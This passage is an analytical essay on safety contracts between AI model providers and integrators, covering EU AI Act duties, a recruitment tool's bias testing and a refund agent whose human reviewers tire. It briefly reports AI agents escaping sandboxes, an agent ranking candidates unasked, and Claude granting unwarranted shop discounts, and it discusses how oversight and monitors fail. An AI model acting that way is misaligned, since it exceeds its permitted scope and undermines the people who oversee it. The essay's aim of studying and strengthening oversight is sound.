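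A provider can combine rows by selling the model to everyone "as is" and offering the guarantee as an extra to customers who meet the conditions, much like the weak contracts of Šljivo and colleagues. If the hospitals in the fourth row paid 20% more for a guarantee, the provider would earn another $3 million a year. That money would have to cover any compensation and a new round of tests for every release, which could make a small market unattractive.

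Safety cases for whole models avoid narrow conditions by guaranteeing less. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) don't think a safety case has to be restricted to a specific use, and they expect many to cover open-ended use by large numbers of people. In their illustrative example, a model is safe enough if the chance of it causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below 1 in 10 million a year. As with DeepMind's argument and RobotCorp, a threshold set for catastrophes is of little use to a single customer. A hospital or an army would need a further safety case for its own application, and that safety case would need the narrow conditions.

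Providers have commercial reasons to avoid narrow conditions. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a market in which a provider charges integrators for fine-tuning its model and then for every use of the result, so each excluded use is lost income. The paper concerns prices and quality rather than safety, but it also suggests a reason to offer guarantees. In the market it describes, policies that make integrators compete harder on quality raise the provider's profits and lower the integrators'. Customers find the quality of AI products hard to judge, and a published error rate would make it easier. A provider might therefore gain from publishing a guarantee that some integrators would rather it didn't.

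Anthropic's conditions cost it far more than the excluded uses were worth, because it made them terms of sale. Its main agreement with the department, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the California court, Anthropic feared that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. The actual loss is probably smaller than the forecast, which is Anthropic's own, because the court suspended the measures it was reviewing within a month. But other providers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after it refused to allow some uses.

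Once the department switched suppliers, the exclusions also stopped protecting anyone from its use of AI. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact from the change. If he is right, a single provider's refusal has little effect on what the military can do, and an effective limit on autonomous weapons would have to bind every supplier or the department itself.

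## What European law makes providers tell integrators

The Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic because it was a valuable customer and could turn to other suppliers. A small firm that builds on a model usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires model providers to give such firms some information regardless of those terms. An amendment of July 2026 adds to these duties, but the additions don't apply until December 2027.

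### Three roles

The Act uses "provider" both for a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market and for one that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. An integrator is therefore usually the provider of the system it has built. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the hospital that buys the assistant. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, counts fine-tuners as a fourth group.

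Model providers have to document their models. Integrators and deployers have their heaviest duties when the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. The hospital assistant would probably be high-risk for the second reason.

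The integrator of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, test its accuracy and show that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer must follow the integrator's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

### What a model provider must hand over now

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give integrators enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which the table sorts into assumptions, guarantees and items that are neither.

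| Item in Annex XII | Type | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Assumption | Mostly concerns users' conduct, which is hard to check |
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Assumption | Gives no promise that the model does the tasks well |
| Tools, infrastructure and software versions needed | Assumption | The integrator can check these |
| Format and maximum size of inputs | Assumption | Ordinary code can check these |
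| Format and maximum size of outputs | Guarantee | Covers the form of an answer, not whether it is right |
| How the model works with outside hardware and software | Either | Depends on what the provider writes |
| Licence | Assumption | A legal condition |
| Release date, distribution, architecture and number of parameters | Neither | Helps to identify the model |
| Type, origin and selection of training and test data | Neither | Evidence about where the model may do badly |

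The only clear guarantee in Annex XII is that the model's answers will have a certain form. It doesn't require an error rate, a test result or a list of known faults. A provider could give the hospital integrator every listed item without revealing how often the model misreads a patient's weight. The general duty to explain limitations might require more, but the Act doesn't specify what. A car-industry safety manual, by contrast, pairs the conditions of use with failure rates.

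Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a standard documentation form. The form marks which fields are for integrators and which are only for the authorities. Instead of listing the kinds of system a model can go into, the provider may list those it should not go into. This suits a general-purpose model, because the provider can exclude a few uses without naming thousands of others. Signatories also agree to answer integrators' justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. An integrator can use such a request to ask for an error rate, although the provider may not have measured the one the integrator needs.

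Signing the Code does not prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### What the 2026 amendment adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote parts of Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain. If an integrator turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the integrator becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system but must cooperate closely. Where relevant, it has to supply:

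- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is much closer to what an integrator needs for a safety case. A known failure mode shows where a guarantee would need an extra assumption, and access for testing lets the integrator measure an error rate in its own configuration. But the duty covers only known limitations, so a provider that has never tested its model on CVs has nothing to disclose about its performance on them. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but mainly for large-scale risks.

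The list applies to the provider of an AI *system*. The amended article instead requires the supplier of an AI *model* to have a written agreement with the maker of the high-risk system, specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully. A model sold through an API together with filters, as Anthropic sells Fable, is hard to classify as one or the other, so an integrator would be wise to ask for all three items on the list in its written agreement.

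The "generally acknowledged state of the art" determines what the agreement must contain. That standard may require little, since Barrett and colleagues found no frontier developer that gives customers component safety cases.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need a written agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Article 53 separately exempts providers of open-source models from giving integrators the Annex XII documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. That is the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. An integrator that builds a recruitment tool on a small open model may therefore have no right to the standard documentation but still need a written agreement with a provider it has never contacted. The provider can't negotiate with everyone who downloads its model. It might put the terms in the licence, but it isn't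 clear whether that would meet the requirement.

Breaking the cooperation or agreement duties can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two is the limit. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to make breaches punishable and extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.

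The amendment entered into force in July 2026, but it postponed the start of the part of the Act that contains Article 25. The table's dates for model providers come from the Parliament's briefing and the European Commission.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
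| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, an integrator is therefore entitled to the Annex XII items but not yet to a list of known failure modes.

### When an integrator becomes a model provider

An integrator that fine-tunes a model may have created a new one and so owe Article 53 documentation itself. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set a threshold for this. As Freshfields, a law firm, explains, the integrator becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that this has happened when

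computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

Annex XII doesn't require the provider to disclose how much computation the original training took. If the integrator can't find or estimate the figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a recruitment firm fine-tunes a model that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about the same computation in both rounds of training, so the firm can compare token counts. The threshold is about 3.3 trillion tokens. The firm trains three times on 50,000 past applications of 500 tokens each, for a total of 75 million tokens. The threshold is about 44,000 times higher, and the firm would need over 2 billion applications to reach it.

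The fallback figure leads to the same conclusion. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so if the model has 20 billion weights, the fine-tuning takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The fallback figure, a third of 10²³, is about 3,700 times as large.

A fine-tune that small can change a model's behaviour greatly, as Qi and colleagues found with datasets of ordinary instructions. The firm's old applications could also teach the model to repeat past discrimination. Compression can weaken refusals without any further training. The amount of computation used to modify a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the original provider's safety results still apply.

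The firm can, though, calculate whether it will reach the threshold before it starts, whereas a threshold based on behaviour would require it to test the model just to learn whether the law applied. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the threshold is meant to catch only exceptional cases, and that even then the modifier's duties are limited to the modification. An integrator with a high-risk system has to test that system anyway, whoever counts as the model's provider. But if a firm stays below the threshold when it fine-tunes a model for a product that isn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot, the original provider's documentation describes the model as it was before fine-tuning, and nobody has to update it.

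### Declaring a product unsuitable for high-risk use

Article 25's duty to cooperate with an integrator doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider could try to avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms of service.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Prohibiting a use in the terms isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. A company that bans recruitment in its terms but shows a recruiter sorting CVs on its website could have to meet the full high-risk duties itself. The draft covers systems, not models sold on their own, and even the final version won't be binding.

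DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, objects that this condition for the exemption may be hard to meet, since many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment and other listed areas in their marketing. The condition still seems reasonable. A provider should be ready to tell customers in recruitment how its product fails there, or remove the examples from its marketing if it doesn't want those customers.

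If a provider consistently prohibits use in recruitment and an integrator builds a recruitment tool anyway, the integrator becomes responsible for a high-risk system and can't use the prohibition as an excuse. It also loses the right to the system provider's help, so it has to show that the tool complies without knowing the failure modes its supplier knows about. It still gets the Annex XII items if Article 53 applies to the model, because that article has no exception for prohibited uses. The duty to have a written agreement has no such exception either, but a provider is more likely to suspend the account than to sign an agreement that supports a use it forbids.

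Article 25 thus treats a broken assumption as somebody's fault, as Cimatti and Tonetta do. But the provider may never learn of the breach, and then the job applicants depend on the integrator to meet its duties unprompted.

### A recruitment tool from start to finish

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, sends them through an API with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Suppose the company wants to sell this tool to a supermarket chain in January 2028.

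Filtering job applications is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk even though the company hasn't changed the underlying model. It is still high-risk if a manager approves every shortlist, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, as Arthur Cox's summary *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* explains. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, and ranking candidates by their CVs very probably counts as profiling.

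The company collects the Annex XII items from the provider and then asks for what they leave out. It asks whether the provider has seen rankings change with a candidate's name, age or CV length. It also asks for access to test the exact version it will use, and for notice before that version is withdrawn. Both sides put this in a written agreement.

The company runs its own test with 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, a man's on one and a woman's on the other. Suppose the shortlisting decision differs in 200 pairs, 130 in favour of the man and 70 in favour of the woman. The net difference is (130 − 70)/2,000, or 3 percentage points. If there were no bias either way, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, by the same formula as for compressed models. The difference is too large to be chance, so the company changes its prompt and repeats the test with new CVs.

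Once the tool passes, the company documents the evidence and carries out the conformity assessment, which doesn't require an outside assessor for recruitment tools. Article 13 requires the company to tell the supermarket what level of accuracy to expect and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to an assume-guarantee contract. For example, the company might state the results of its tests on German-language applications for entry-level retail jobs, using a given model version and cut-off score. Annex XII doesn't require the model provider to give the company a similar statement.

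When using the tool, the supermarket has to follow the instructions, appoint people who can overrule the tool, monitor it and tell applicants about it. If the supermarket uses the tool for applications in Polish, it is operating outside the stated conditions, and the company's results no longer cover that use.

An unplanned change that affects the tool's compliance or its intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. Whoever makes the change becomes responsible for it. The table applies Schnurr's examples to the supermarket.

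| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The supermarket also ranks its own staff for promotion, adds attendance data and analyses candidates' videos | Probably |
| It uses the tool for all its jobs, not only entry-level ones | Unclear |
| It retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear |
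| The company replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends partly on whether the first assessment planned for it |

The company can prepare for the last of these by writing into its first assessment that any new model must pass the test with paired CVs and the other original tests before release. Planning for more changes makes the first assessment more expensive but reduces the chance of having to repeat it. This is probably worth the money, since providers release new models every few months.

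If the launch were brought forward to November 2027, the supermarket could keep using an unassessed tool for years. The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change. However, if the provider retires the old model, the company has to switch to a new one, and that may be a significant enough change to end the exemption.

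### Complaints about the duties

The uncertain rows in the table are one reason that critics call the law vague. Schnurr asks for clear criteria, and for lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software. (His work had support from members of the research centre CERRE, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he alone is responsible for its views.)

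General assistants are a harder case. If an HR employee asks one to summarise CVs or compare candidates, it is unclear whether the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such a change would make many ordinary users providers of high-risk systems. An agent might even start ranking candidates when nobody deployed it to do so.

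Schnurr also gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and the ward's alarm system uses this estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. The first system's supplier then releases an update that improves the estimates for elderly patients. This probably isn't a substantial modification, because the supplier had planned and declared it. But a given score now means something different, so the alarms may work less well although they haven't changed. This is a failure of composition, because each system has been assessed but one no longer provides what another assumes. It would help to require notice to the suppliers of connected systems before such an update.

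The duties may also be too heavy for the time and guidance available. The European Union accepted this in part when it postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and a year for regulated products. In the regulation postponing them, it admitted that the burden was heavier than expected, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the Parliament's briefing, they had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management.

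The Commission is responding to the complaint about vagueness by preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary template terms for contracts between integrators and their suppliers. Companies worried about disclosing too much can rely on the Act's protection for trade secrets, but a provider could use that protection to withhold details an integrator needs about a failure.

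The complaint that the rules are vague seems stronger than the complaint that they are burdensome, at least for large model providers. Companies that already publish long system cards can describe known failures with little extra work. A small integrator has more to lose from unclear rules, because it may have to pay for a new assessment each time it misjudges whether a change is substantial. The model contract terms could help it most by setting a standard list of what to ask for: the error rate on a named task, the test conditions, the known failures and notice of any change.

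## Which assumptions can be checked, and by whom

With standard terms, an integrator would know what to ask for, but a written condition protects nobody unless someone can find out when it fails. The table covers ten conditions from the earlier cases.

| Assumption | Example | Who can observe it, and when | Test | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fable 5's new classifier | The provider, at every request; the integrator sees only a name | Compare new answers with a reference set | Repeat the acceptance tests |
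| Unmodified weights | 4-bit copies | Whoever runs the file, each time it loads | Compare checksums, including any LoRA file | Treat it as a new model |
| Scaffold | Map-reduce | The integrator, at each software release | Log the full text of every call | Retest, or restore the old scaffold |
| Tools exposed | JARVIS | The integrator, at every call | Compare the call with a list of permitted tools | Block the call |
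| Human approval | Maven | The organisation using the system, during operation | Plant wrong requests and count how many the reviewers catch | Slow the agent down or add a code check |
| Isolation | The Hugging Face break-in | Whoever runs the sandbox, before and during use | Attack the sandbox and monitor outgoing traffic | Stop the agent |
| Users' age | Kumma | Parents, at any time; the toymaker, only if it asks | Parental consent or an identity check | Switch to children's settings or end access |
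| Users' honesty | The 2025 espionage campaign | Often nobody at the time; the provider, sometimes, afterwards | Look for patterns across an account | Suspend and investigate |
| Purpose of use | The Pentagon's use of Claude | The customer; an auditor afterwards, with access to its records | Compare recorded decisions with the permitted uses | Suspend access where possible |
| Language or subject area | The supermarket's Polish applications | The integrator, at every request | Classify each input | Pass the case to a person |

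### Why software is easier to check than people

An engineer can check most conditions on software directly, for example by reading a file or a list of tools. An integrator who compares checksums doesn't have to take the supplier's word for which file is running. Conditions on people are usually harder to check. To learn a user's purpose, a provider has to ask the user or infer it from what the user types, and a dishonest user can mislead the provider either way. The language of a message is an exception, because the provider can tell it from the message.

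Even a condition on software can be hard to check for someone who doesn't run it. An integrator who pays for a model through an API receives only text, so a dishonest host could secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model, scores how surprising each of 200 answers from the host would be if that model had written it, adjusts for the host's settings and counts the answers that are still very surprising. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit never detected it. The audit also requires the advertised model's weights, so no customer could use it to check Fable. *AgentProv*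 (2026) compares an agent's choices of tools with those of a trusted reference, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

A host can offer stronger evidence by running its software in a protected area of a chip. The chip measures the code and signs the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to a model's weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that a named safety filter ran before an answer went out. The system detected all the tampering the researchers simulated and made responses 34% slower on average. But one of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, so Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker, as *Hardware-rooted attestation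 for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out.

Isolation is a condition on software, and whether it holds depends on how hard somebody tries to break it. IBM recounts that a configuration mistake in a test gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access. An engineer could catch such a mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run. This check would not have revealed the previously unknown weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found.

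A program can record every time a person approves an action, but the record doesn't show whether the person was paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. The company then had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so people with more to lose may do better. Effort may not be enough, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden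 defect.

### A draft contract for a refund agent

Suppose an integrator builds a customer-service agent for an online clothing shop. The agent reads orders, talks to customers and proposes refunds for a staff member to approve. The model's provider and the integrator agree on the contract below, whose figures are all illustrative. Its assumptions are safety application conditions of the kind Barrett and colleagues recommend.

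| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the named model version, instructions and scaffold | At each start, software compares the version name and checksums with the recorded ones |
| The payment system pays at most $200 per order, and staff take over after three refused requests | Every night, software tries to exceed both limits |
| Order records give the correct price and delivery date | Every day, the shop compares 100 orders with payment and courier records |
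| Staff reject at least 80% of the wrong refunds they see | Every month, a supervisor plants 50 wrong refunds, and staff must reject at least 45 |
| Customers write in English about the shop's own orders | A classifier sends all other messages to staff |

The pass mark of 45 is higher than 80% of 50 to allow for luck. A team with a true catch rate of 80% would reach 45 only about 5% of the time.

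Under these assumptions, the provider guarantees that:

- when the shop's policy forbids a refund, the agent proposes one in at most 1 in 100 requests
- when the policy permits a refund, the agent proposes the right one in at least 95 of 100 requests.

An agent that refused everyone would satisfy a contract that only limits forbidden refunds. Like SOPBench, the customer-service tests in *PolicyGuide* (2026) cover both requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids.

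The contract doesn't assume that customers are honest, because nobody could check that. If the policy accepts damage reports without a photograph and a customer falsely reports that a coat arrived torn, the refund complies with the policy and the shop bears the loss, which the payment limit caps at $200.

The evidence comes from testing the finished configuration with 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 permitted ones. If the agent wrongly proposes a refund for 4 of the forbidden requests and handles 965 of the permitted ones correctly, both results support the guarantees with 95% confidence. The test customers have to include people who plead, lie and claim special authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop and gave steep discounts when employees asked for them. A later version lost more than $1,000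 at the Wall Street Journal's offices.

Scoring has to cover the steps as well as the outcome, to catch violations such as processing a return the customer never confirmed, an example in *CXBench* (2026). The scoring software needs checking too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited 300 records of older customer-service agents and found that the original labelling program had matched some actions with the wrong results. Correcting this raised the count of spending violations from 64 to 79.

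The contract also needs a rule for unmet assumptions. If a test fails or is overdue, the agent may still talk to customers, but staff decide every refund. Both guarantees lapse from the date of the last test that passed, because the breach could have started at any time after it. The integrator rechecks all refunds made since that date. The guarantees resume when the assumption holds again or when the agent passes the full test under the new conditions.

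### Tired reviewers

In the safety case, the integrator claims that wrong refunds will cost the shop less than $1,000 a month. The shop receives 2,000 forbidden requests a month, worth $100 each on average. The agent proposes a refund for at most 20 of them and staff reject at least 16 of those, so at most 4 get through, costing the shop about $400 a month.

After Christmas, returns pile up and shifts get longer. By the afternoon, most reviewers approve whatever appears. Suppose they reject only 5% of wrong refunds, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session. About 19 wrong refunds would then get through each month, costing $1,900.

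The supervisor plants the test refunds at the start of each shift, when the reviewers are fresh, so the reviewers keep passing the test. The model still meets its guarantee, the payment limit still works, and the records contain a human approval for every refund. The number of rejected refunds falls from 16 a month to 1. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in the agent and cut reviewers as a result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through.

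If the shop's accountants eventually notice the losses, an integrator who follows the contract will recheck too few refunds. The contract calls for rechecking refunds made since the last passed test, which was a few weeks ago, but the problem began earlier, after Christmas. Planting the wrong refunds at random times during shifts would have tested the reviewers under their normal working conditions.

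The integrator could also write a safety case that doesn't rely on the reviewers. With 20 wrong proposals a month and a limit of $200 each, the shop can lose at most $4,000 a month, even if staff approve everything. If it can afford that, it doesn't need to prove that its reviewers are alert, though it should still keep them.

### Whether a model can be safe

Some researchers would object to asking the provider for any safety guarantee about a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which may be identical to an honest one. The harm is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong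 outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards, from an account's whole history.

Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) makes a similar point with a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", no matter how clever the model inside it is.

The refund contract supports much of this. A customer's message about a torn coat reads the same whether or not the coat is torn, so even a better model couldn't tell from the message, but the payment limit caps the loss if the claim is false. Whether a refund is wrong also depends on the shop, since refunding a coat after 40 days is a mistake if the shop allows 30 days but correct if it allows 60.

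Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

The case for building safeguards into the model itself is strongest when the model may run without a system around it, as with downloaded weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*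 (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant method so far, but calls the safety of open models an unsolved problem.

The choice of model matters for the refund agent too. If the shop changed only the model, to one that proposed a refund for 1 in 5 forbidden requests, the most it could lose in a month would rise from $4,000 to $80,000. The payment limit also doesn't restrict what the agent says. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that businesses are having to pay when their chatbots invent policies. If the agent promises a customer a 90-day return period that doesn't exist, the shop may have to honour it. Only a model that rarely invents rules, or a check on every message, reduces that risk.

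Bensalem and colleagues want to join the layers with contracts, in which each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. They argue that no single check is enough, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. The refund model can judge from the conversation whether a request fits the policy, but the payment system can check at the moment of payment whether another employee has already refunded the order. Bensalem and colleagues consider three layers the minimum, with the last controlling physical movement. That suits a robot better than a refund, which involves no movement, but the principle also works with two layers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a similar division, with models interpreting and planning and independent mechanisms enforcing the limits.

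The tired reviewers show how layers can fail together on paper and in practice, because the safety case relied on a layer that had almost stopped working. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that designers of AI systems rarely state how safety in one layer depends on the others. The refund contract's main advantage over an ordinary stack of filters is that it states these dependencies, but it still needed a better test.

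A contract also removes part of the disagreement. Under the formal definition, meeting a contract is a property of the component, so a provider can claim that its model meets the refund contract without claiming that the model, or the shop's agent, is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models because it would make liability simple, with companies paying if the model's guarantee failed and not otherwise. But the shop lost money even though the provider's guarantee held throughout. The integrator is responsible for that loss because it had agreed to test the reviewers and tested them only when they were fresh.
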